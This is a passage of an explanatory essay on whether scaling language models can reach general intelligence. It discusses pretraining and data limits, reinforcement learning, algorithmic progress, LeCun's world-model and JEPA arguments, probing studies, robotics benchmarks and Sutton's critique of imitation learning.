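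The data are too limited to decide between these accounts. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its later models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka wants the same losses plotted against computing power instead of dates. Without such a plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in losses came from scale and how much from better methods.

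### Whether the text is running out

Sutskever had another reason to expect that pretraining as developers then practiced it would end. He told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that computing power keeps growing but the supply of training data does not, because there is only one internet.

Hoffmann's results imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, so the text required grows with the square root of computing power. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run a hundred times larger needs about 180 trillion. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. Companies also use more than 20 tokens per parameter, because they train relatively small models for much longer to get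 models that are cheaper to run.

Better selection of training data has so far mattered a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. Losses on different datasets are hard to compare, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer architectures and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick the pages that would improve a model most.

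This is encouraging for developers only up to a point, since filtering can't keep improving a fixed collection forever. Large models may also gain less from filtering, because they have room to learn from mediocre text and because heavy filtering leaves so little text that they have to train on the same pages dozens of times. The usual answer is synthetic data, which is text that models write. Patel and Han didn't test whether it can replace human text. They see no particular reason to expect progress to stall, but they note that if synthetic data helps only a little, the main source of progress in pretraining will run out.

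OpenAI's improvement in 2026 is weak evidence against a data shortage, because OpenAI measured it on code. Code is probably the easiest kind of text to generate as training data, since a computer can run a program and discard it if it fails. Loss on code could therefore fall even if good prose were scarce. The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues also extends to 2032, so it's too early to call it wrong.

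### Scaling moves to reasoning

Developers reply that they were already scaling something else when the warnings about pretraining appeared. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that in mid-2023 an internal project called RLSlow convinced OpenAI that it could scale the training of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a chain of thought. That was more than a year before the reports about GPT-4's disappointing successor. In the slides *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, OpenAI researcher Wei calls this a second paradigm of scaling, after next-word prediction. By 2025, the company had evidence that it worked. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that more computing power improved performance in large-scale reinforcement learning, as it had in pretraining, after OpenAI increased both training compute and reasoning at test time by another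 factor of ten.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published figures that separate the effects of pretraining from those of the reinforcement learning that follows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that the loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings varied, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but the direction of the differences is hard to explain if pretraining mostly determines ability.

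Ord accepted that the switch to reasoning had worked and examined how much more compute further progress would take. In an October 2025 essay, "How Well Does RL Scale?", he used OpenAI's charts to estimate that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in test-time compute. He estimated that an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

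His argument depends on how much of the training budget reinforcement learning used at the start. If it uses 1%, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. If it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Developers could therefore scale up reinforcement learning cheaply only while it was a small share of the budget. Test-time compute has a different drawback. A company pays for training once, but if it makes a model think ten times longer, every answer costs about ten times as much.

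The slowdown that this argument seemed to predict had not arrived a year later. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's made a similar jump only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that each company may have gotten a single speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. If so, what looks like ongoing acceleration is two one-time gains, and Ord's concern about what comes next still applies. Part of the gain in 2026 may also have come from OpenAI's better pretraining, which Ord's calculation did not cover.

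*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes how some recent models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they ever used on one during training. With an earlier kind of test-time scaling, extra computing power stopped helping at about the level the model had trained with. The change makes expensive reasoning more worthwhile. High costs per task will still rule out many everyday uses, but they matter much less for a proof or a drug design, which somebody has to find only once.

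### How much comes from better methods

Test-time compute and reinforcement learning are ways to use computing power, but they are also methods that researchers had to invent or make practical. It is hard to measure how much progress comes from methods, partly because benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so there may be no useful test for comparing a model from 2021 with one from 2025.

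*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) solved this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results on both make it possible to estimate statistically how A compares with C. The study then combined these capability scores with estimates of the computing power used to train each model. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, developers need about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and about 3 × 10^24 the year after.

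Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023 found a threefold improvement each year, similar to the figure that Genewein and colleagues use. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold improvement each year from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power. Their developers could train them on the outputs of larger existing models, an option the first developers to reach that level lacked. At the other extreme, the two improvements that Patel and Han measured combine to a factor of about 44 over six years, or less than a doubling each year. They worked with tiny models and left out reinforcement learning, so their figure probably understates what the large companies have gained.

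The size of the model affects these estimates because some methods bring large gains only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that passes each token through only some parts of the network, is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the same point about the transformer, whose advantage over the networks it replaced grows with scale. A company that adopts such a method while enlarging its models gains more than either change would bring alone, and that gain can't be divided cleanly between the two.

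Some methods also make large training runs possible. As a network grows, the adjustments to its parameters can explode or vanish, and chips can run out of memory. Patel and Han think that research on model design may have contributed most by removing such obstacles, a benefit that barely shows up when efficiency is measured at small scale.

Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He added that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. McCandlish, a fellow co-founder who worked with him on the 2020 scaling laws, said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, according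 to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to that post notes that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the figure, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which means many of the 2026 Claude models used at most five times as many. Under the 2020 scaling law, a fivefold increase lowers the loss by about 8%. That alone is unlikely to account for the difference between GPT-4, which struggled with many school mathematics problems, and the models of 2026.

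These findings count against the view that scale alone is enough. At Ho and colleagues' rate of improvement, a company that kept its 2023 methods and only built larger models would have needed 6^3 = 216 times as much computing power to match a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations. Under Hoffmann's rule, it would also have needed about 270 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text that Villalobos and colleagues thought existed. Even then it might have failed, since a larger predictor doesn't necessarily acquire the skills that reinforcement learning teaches.

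The same evidence favors the scale-plus-improvement view, because the new methods produced results without replacing the basic approach. Sutskever was right that research mattered again, but much of it took place inside the companies that were scaling. The evidence doesn't show that developers will overcome the next obstacle in the same way. Continual learning, for example, may require a larger change than any they have made since 2023.

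### Why computing power still matters

Even if better methods account for so much, the companies keep buying more chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. This money pays for much more than each model's final training run, including serving customers and running experiments.

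Experiments are one reason that better methods don't make computing power unimportant. Researchers often can't tell in advance which ideas will work, so they have to train models to find out, and an idea that works only at large scale needs a large test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

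(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling only the labor raises the pace by 46%, doubling only the computing power raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. The exponents behind these figures are rough guesses. The important feature is that more of one input makes the other more useful, since researchers need computers to test their ideas, and computing power is wasted without researchers to come up with experiments worth running.

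Pachocki goes further, regarding new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling, and says that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing power. Kaplan, who may seem to disagree, also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two are mostly considering different quantities, since a single model may need fairly little computing power even if working out how to build it takes a great deal. Pachocki's correlation is still weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that can afford the most chips can also hire the most researchers.

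Spending can't keep growing at the present rate for long. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled every year from $40 billion, it would pass $600 billion in two years and $2.5 trillion in three, which is more than any company now takes in in a year. Efficiency gains could continue after spending growth slows, but some depend on ever larger models, and all depend on experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, a company with a fixed supply of computing power would need about three and a half times as much research labor to double its pace of software progress.

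## Whether predicting text can teach a model how the world works

Lowering a model's prediction error is worth the money only if the model also gains useful knowledge. A network that predicts the next word of a physics lecture may have learned some physics or just how physics lecturers talk. The companies assume that very good prediction requires a world model, which a system can use to predict the effects of actions. LeCun thinks that predicting text can't produce a world model good enough for general intelligence.

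The idea of a world model comes from psychology. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets people try out alternatives before acting. AI researchers often write a world model as a function p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ when a system takes action a in state s. If s is a glass near the edge of a table and a is a shove, a good world model gives a high probability to broken glass on the floor. Some researchers reserve the term for a learned function of this kind, while others apply it to general-purpose simulators, according to *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has complained that the term can now stand for everything current AI systems lack, according to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*.

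Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that a model contains a world model, meaning that researchers can read the state of some environment from its internal activity. The second is that the model uses this world model, so that changing the representation changes what the model does. The third is that the world model is accurate enough to plan with, even in situations that the training data didn't cover. A model could contain a world model that it doesn't use, or use one that is too inaccurate for planning.

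### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun now runs AMI Labs, which he started after leaving Meta. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides of an April lecture at Brown University, argues roughly as follows:

1. To handle a new situation intelligently, a system has to predict the consequences of possible actions and search for a sequence that achieves its goal.
2. Agents built on language models don't do this. They map a situation directly to an action.
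3. Much of the knowledge such predictions require comes through the senses, and text doesn't contain it.
4. The method that works for text, which is to predict the data itself piece by piece, fails on images, video and other continuous data.
5. Human-level AI therefore needs a different design, and researchers who want to build it shouldn't work on language models.

Few people in the field would reject the first premise. The claim that language-model agents can't predict the effects of their actions was more accurate in 2022, when LeCun first published the argument in full. A reasoning model can now write out several plans and their likely results, then drop the bad plans before it acts. This is a kind of planning, although it is only as good as the model's predictions.

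LeCun supports his claim about the senses by comparing how much data a child and a language model receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibers of the optic nerves each carry one byte per second, the child has received about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each has received slightly less, 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. When LeCun (2024) made the same comparison at Harvard in *Objective-Driven AI*, the child had received 50 times as much data as the model. Since then, he has cut his estimate of what each fiber carries by 90%, and training sets have grown.

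Counting bytes is a poor way to compare visual data with text, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while people mostly write down what they think is worth saying. Children born blind receive no visual data and still learn how the world works. But text rarely includes some kinds of information. For example, few people have written down how hard one can squeeze a full paper cup before the lid comes off, because readers can find out by trying. To fill this gap, the companies also train on images and video, so whether their models can learn what text leaves out depends largely on whether their methods work on such data.

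### Whether errors compound

In his 2024 lecture, LeCun also gave a mathematical argument that language models of this type are "doomed". Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer is right about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

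The algebra is right, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it assumes the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and a model can't recover from one. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

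A model's errors tend to cluster in the problems it misunderstands, and it may make none in the others. Suppose a model misreads one problem in ten and gets 10% of the steps in that problem wrong, but solves the other nine perfectly. Its average error rate is 1% per step, and at least 90% of its 100-step answers are right. If each step independently had a 1% chance of error, only 37% would be right.

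Recovery makes an even bigger difference. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a process that switches between being on track and off track. If a model on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a model off track recovers with probability r, its chance of being on track settles at

r / (r + e)

With e at 1% and r at 10%, that is about 91% after either 100 or 1,000 steps. Length no longer matters much, and the result depends mainly on how quickly the model detects its mistakes compared with how often it makes them.

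A defender of LeCun could reply that e was meant to count only errors that put a correct answer out of reach. A false step that a reasoning model later corrects would then not count. Under this definition the formula still holds if e can vary from step to step, but it is no longer persuasive, because nobody has shown that unrecoverable errors happen anywhere near 1% of the time.

Long agent runs suggest that models do recover from mistakes. Genewein and colleagues cite a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language. If each line takes ten tokens, that is five million tokens. Under LeCun's formula, a model would need to make no more than about one irrecoverable error per seven million tokens to have even a 50% chance of success. A model probably makes far more mistakes than that, but compilers and tests expose them. Miranda proposes using a proof checker to measure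 how much of the improvement comes from outside feedback. LeCun's worry still has some force where nothing exposes a mistake, as in a long historical essay built on a false date.

It also applies to LeCun's own design. His planner feeds each predicted state back into its world model to predict the next one, so errors can build up there too, and Zidan and colleagues list compounding errors among the field's persistent problems. The remedy is to observe the world again and revise the plan. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, count this kind of correction as an advantage of world models over language models, but a language-model agent does the same when it reads an error message. In his 2026 slides, LeCun leaves out the formula and concentrates on a better argument.

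### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Text is unusually easy to predict in that the number of possible next tokens is limited. A network can give a probability to each of 100,000 tokens, but it can't do this for every possible image. A grayscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

A developer could instead train the network to output its single best guess and penalize the squared error of each pixel. Suppose a ball is about to roll off a ridge and is equally likely to fall left or right. A pixel in either landing spot will be 1 if the ball is there and 0 if it isn't, so a guess of one half has the lowest expected error. The network therefore learns to draw a faint ball in both places, even though the ball can only fall to one side. LeCun and two colleagues encountered this blurring in video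 prediction work they published in 2016.

Diffusion models get around this problem. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible image remains. Different noise gives a different image, so the model can produce either outcome without averaging them. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that combines diffusion with token-by-token prediction, handles text, images, video and 3D, and generates up to a minute of video. World Labs reports that the model keeps improving with more training compute. LeCun's claim in his slides that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on such data is now hard to defend as a claim about generating it.

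He has a stronger objection, which is that these models spend effort on the wrong things. To predict a street scene in full, a model has to draw every leaf on every tree, when a driver needs to know that the car in front is braking. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes its predictions about a summary of the scene:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the current observation x, such as a short video clip, into a list of numbers E(x), its representation.
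2. A predictor takes E(x) and an action a, and outputs a guess P(E(x), a) at the representation of what will happen next.
3. An encoder turns the observation that actually comes next, y, into its own representation E(y).
4. The training program adjusts the networks to bring the guess closer to E(y).

The quantity that training reduces is

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between the guess and the truth. The networks never have to reproduce a pixel, so the encoder can drop whatever it can't predict, such as the leaves. But the encoder could also make this term zero without learning anything, by giving every scene the same representation. R is a penalty that prevents this collapse, and λ sets its weight. One recent version of R pushes the representations toward a bell-shaped spread in every direction, which is impossible if they are all the same. Other versions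 of the method omit the penalty and use a slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the targets.

To plan, a robot encodes its current camera image and an image of the goal. It then runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It can carry out the first part of that sequence, look again and replan.

This design is attractive, but the details an encoder can predict are not always the ones that matter. A hairline crack in a glass is a minor detail of the image, but it determines whether the glass will survive the dishwasher.

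The design has improved quickly in 2026. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one model to predict the next state and propose actions. Compared with earlier JEPAs, the model raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with long sequences of steps. It also planned 32 times faster. The model can also act on its proposals without planning, which brings back some of the mapping from situation to action that LeCun criticizes in language models.

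A follow-up called JEPA Dots keeps the wording of an instruction separate from the robot's prediction of what its action will do. A robot that lifts a red cup should expect the same result whether its owner asked for the red cup or the blue one, but in a simpler design the wording can alter the prediction. 智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026) reports that JEPA Dots, with 39 million parameters, completed 84.9% of attempts on 40 simulated tasks, slightly more than two other small robot models.

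These are good results for such small models, but the JEPA Dots figure comes from tasks it had trained on, so it doesn't measure what LeCun calls intelligence, the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training. LeWAM still fails more than half the time on long tasks, where a planner should be most useful. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new papers from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but found current models brittle.

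### What researchers find inside language models

Researchers can partly test by experiment whether text prediction produces world models. The classic experiment used Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games, written only as lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the board or the rules, and only about one in 10,000 of its predictions was illegal. It did almost as well on openings that the researchers had removed from its training data, so it hadn't simply memorized games.

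Li's team then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong on less than 2% of squares, compared with about 26% when they tried it on an untrained network. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that an even simpler probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) puts the simpler probe's accuracy above 99%.

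A probe shows only that the model's internal activity contains information about the board, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers edited that activity to flip a disc. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. Othello-GPT therefore contains a model of the board and uses it, which refutes the view that a next-token predictor can learn only which symbols tend to follow which.

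Full-scale language models provide similar evidence. Researchers have read the approximate location of cities from the internal activity of Meta's Llama-2. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picked the rhyming word for a couplet before it started the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a different line that ended in a different rhyme. A model trained to predict one token at a time can evidently learn to look further ahead.

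None of this shows that the world models are accurate, and Keyon Vafa and colleagues have found that they often aren't. In 2024 they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from Manhattan taxi rides. The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn. But the street map implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist, and when the researchers forced a detour at about 1% of turns, a model that had found nearly every destination reached only about two-thirds of them. A model trained on random routes handled detours much better than one trained on efficient ones. This suggests that the training data was partly to blame, since efficient routes don't show how to recover from a detour.

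Their 2025 experiment tested whether a model that learns to predict well also learns the underlying law. They trained a transformer on many simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next, and it did this very well. Then they trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fit its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The formula the program found looked nothing like this, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. General-purpose language models of the time, given worked examples in the prompt, did no better.

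One can predict orbits without knowing about forces, as Kepler did decades before Newton. The transformer's training didn't reward it for finding the force, so it is not very surprising that it didn't find it. When Vafa's team applied the same test to Othello, they found that models tended to treat different boards as equivalent if they allowed the same next moves. A model learns as much about the state of the world as its predictions require, which may be less than another task needs. That is a problem for the companies' assumption, but it would also affect a JEPA trained on the same orbits, because predicting a representation of a planet's path doesn't require a concept of force either.

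Developers can make the prediction task harder, for example by training a model to predict several steps at once. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this with small transformers trained on street networks in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. After training to predict only the next step, positions that led to the same place two steps later had representations no more alike than random pairs, with a similarity of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical. Training to predict two steps raised the similarity to 0.26.

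But looking ahead could also teach a model roads that don't exist. When the data contained only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, a simple model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by penalizing the model when its prediction of its own future internal state differed from the state it later reached. The model still generates one token at a time, but part of its training now resembles that of a JEPA.

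### The octopus

Some critics dismiss such experiments because they think a system that has encountered only text can't know what the text is about. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this argument in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about English or life on land, but it is good at spotting patterns. After a while, it cuts the cable and starts answering in one person's place.

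The octopus can manage small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her, and asks what to do when she has only some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, so they think a system can't learn it from text alone, however much text it sees. They accept that a system could learn meaning from text paired with something else.

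When Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its answers were useless. Current models give sensible ones. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that this proves little, because the internet has plenty of advice about bears, while their octopus had only two people's messages. But that reply weakens the thought experiment, which is persuasive largely because the octopus has so little to go on. If the octopus had read everything people had written about bears, sticks and leverage, it would be far less obvious that it couldn't help.

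In another reply, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, and text records many of those relations. Few people have seen an electron, so most understand the word largely through its connections to charge, atoms and current. Othello-GPT is a small example of how sequences of symbols can carry the structure of what they describe. Alaswad and colleagues object that different states of the world can produce the same description, so nobody can always recover the state from the words alone. More text narrows the possibilities, but it may never fully specify some things, such as the feel of a slipping rope.

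The argument matters less to the companies' plans than it did in 2020. Unlike the octopus, their models now train on pictures as well as text, and through reinforcement learning they run code and learn from the results. Whether such a model understands what it says is a serious question about minds, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind define AGI by what a system can do.

### Whether language models already are world models

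Dubois thinks language models are a special case of world models, so the choice between them is a false one. He describes a world model by its states, its actions, and a rule for how each action changes the state. In a language model, he argues, the state is the text so far, an action is choosing the next token, and the rule is to add that token to the end.

A language model does fit the definition, but this proves very little, because a typewriter fits it too. The typewriter's state is the text on the page, an action is a keystroke, and the rule is to add the letter. Under this definition, the world that a language model models is the text itself, and LeCun never doubted that a language model could keep track of text. Dubois concedes that the rule is trivial and that everything interesting lies in how the model chooses tokens. His evidence that a language model contains a model of anything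 beyond the text comes from experiments such as Othello-GPT, which don't depend on the definition.

The more useful part of his paper describes how to move from one design to the other in steps. A developer can train a language model to predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then the model's own next internal state, and finally the representation of a future observation after an action. A model that does the last of these is a JEPA. Every step but the last can use ordinary text. Predicting several tokens improved results on one coding test by 15%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek adopted the method for a major model. If Dubois is right, developers could achieve much of what LeCun wants by continuing to modify the present approach.

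The last step, however, requires records of what a system observed, what it did and what it observed next. Dubois estimates that about a billion such samples exist, compared with ten trillion tokens of text. He also thinks nobody has found an architecture that suits continuous data as well as the transformer suits text. Existing JEPAs for video often use a transformer that cuts each frame into patches and treats them much like tokens. So LeCun's program faces its own data shortage, and it borrows more from language models than his advice to abandon them suggests.

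Alaswad and colleagues compared the two kinds of system directly. They wrote the rules of a new game, FLUX, in plain English and turned them into a simulator. Agents trained in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while language models that had only the written rules won about 11%. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the position. This is good evidence that an explicit record of the state helps, but the comparison is lopsided because only the agents had practiced with a working copy of the game. A language model that can write code could also build its own simulator, as GPT-6 Astra did with puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

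### The test of robots

If LeCun is right, language models should fail at robotics. In his slides, he asks why AI that can pass the bar exam can't clear a dinner table, and observes that any ten-year-old can do that and fill the dishwasher without being taught.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, meaning one that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. It is close to the direct mapping from situation to action that LeCun thinks is inadequate. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its success rate was 93% at closing a toolbox lid and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, while the previous model scored 0% on both.

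A humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with 96% success. One model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google didn't disclose the number of attempts or how long they took, and a factory might find a 4% failure rate too high. The task is also narrow, so the result is better evidence of reliability than of coping with new situations.

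General-purpose language models are a better test of what broad training has taught, because their developers didn't build them mainly for robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, doing it well after five attempts. A later, more systematic test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), put models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

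GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But at loading a dishwasher, which is LeCun's example, all the models together put in only five dishes in 90 episodes, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

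Simulated objects can behave differently from real ones, so tests with physical robots matter more. The robotics company XDOF gave language models control of real two-armed robots and repeated each of 16 tasks 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and that two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope, which no earlier model in the test had managed, and spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 attempts. LeCun said language models couldn't handle continuous, high-dimensional problems, and handling soft things that fold in countless ways is one of them.

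*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks general-purpose language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most real-world tasks remain unsolved.

These results show that a system built around token prediction can control a body in unfamiliar scenes, which LeCun's argument gave little reason to expect. They don't show that text alone was enough, because the models interpret camera images and so learned from more than words. Some of their skill also comes from writing a program, running it and correcting it when it fails. LeCun may still be right that another design would learn such skills from much less data. Nobody has yet trained a JEPA with anything like the resources behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so the comparison favors the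 companies partly because they have spent much more.

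## Whether learning from human data limits what a model can become

Unlike LeCun, who objects to what language models predict, Sutton objects that they learn by imitating people. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate what people wrote. A system that learns from experience takes an action, observes the result, and changes its behavior to get better results. The companies use both methods, since reinforcement learning is a kind of learning from experience, but Sutton thinks they are wrong to begin with imitation.

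### Sutton's case against language models

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a language model can't learn from experience because it has no goal. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A goal makes some actions better than others, so a system that has one can act, see how things turn out and learn from the result. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say, but in a conversation it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. Sutton also denies that its training gives it useful prior knowledge for later learning. Prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and he thinks that for a language model there is no truth to guess at.

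Patel replied that anyone can ask a model what a user will probably say next and get a reasonable forecast. Sutton answered that the model wouldn't be surprised if the user said something else, and wouldn't change as a result.

He is right about a model with frozen parameters, but he draws too sharp a line between predicting what people say and predicting what will happen. Training text includes customers' answers to emails, the results of experiments and the scores of football matches. To predict that text well, a network has to predict outcomes, and the next token shows whether it was right. But the network never sees the outcomes of its own actions in pretraining, so it can read about many other people's failures without learning what it would get wrong itself.

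Reinforcement learning supplies such outcomes. When Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he called mathematics a special case, more like planning with known rules, and said a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. His claim that language models lack a goal therefore applies to pretraining but not to everything the companies do. The rest of his argument depends on whether starting with human data does lasting harm.

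Sutton expects language models to reach the limits of human data and lose to systems that can get more data from experience. He bases this on his own essay, "The Bitter Lesson". Language models use enormous computing power, as the essay recommends, but they also build in human knowledge, which it warns against. He told Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add scalable learning later, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because researchers become psychologically locked into the approach they started with.

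The history he relies on mostly concerns rules that programmers wrote by hand, and faster computers didn't help them write more. Pretraining extracts knowledge from text automatically, so it improves with computing power as long as there is enough text. The companies have also moved a large share of their computing power to reinforcement learning within a few years, which suggests they are not locked into imitation.

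Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how much human intelligence depends on learning from other people. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He thinks someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Even if he is right, the companies measure AGI against human work, and nearly all of that work relies on knowledge that people got from other people. A machine that was excellent at learning by trial and error would still have to acquire that knowledge, and reading is an efficient way to do so.

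### AlphaZero and the "era of experience"

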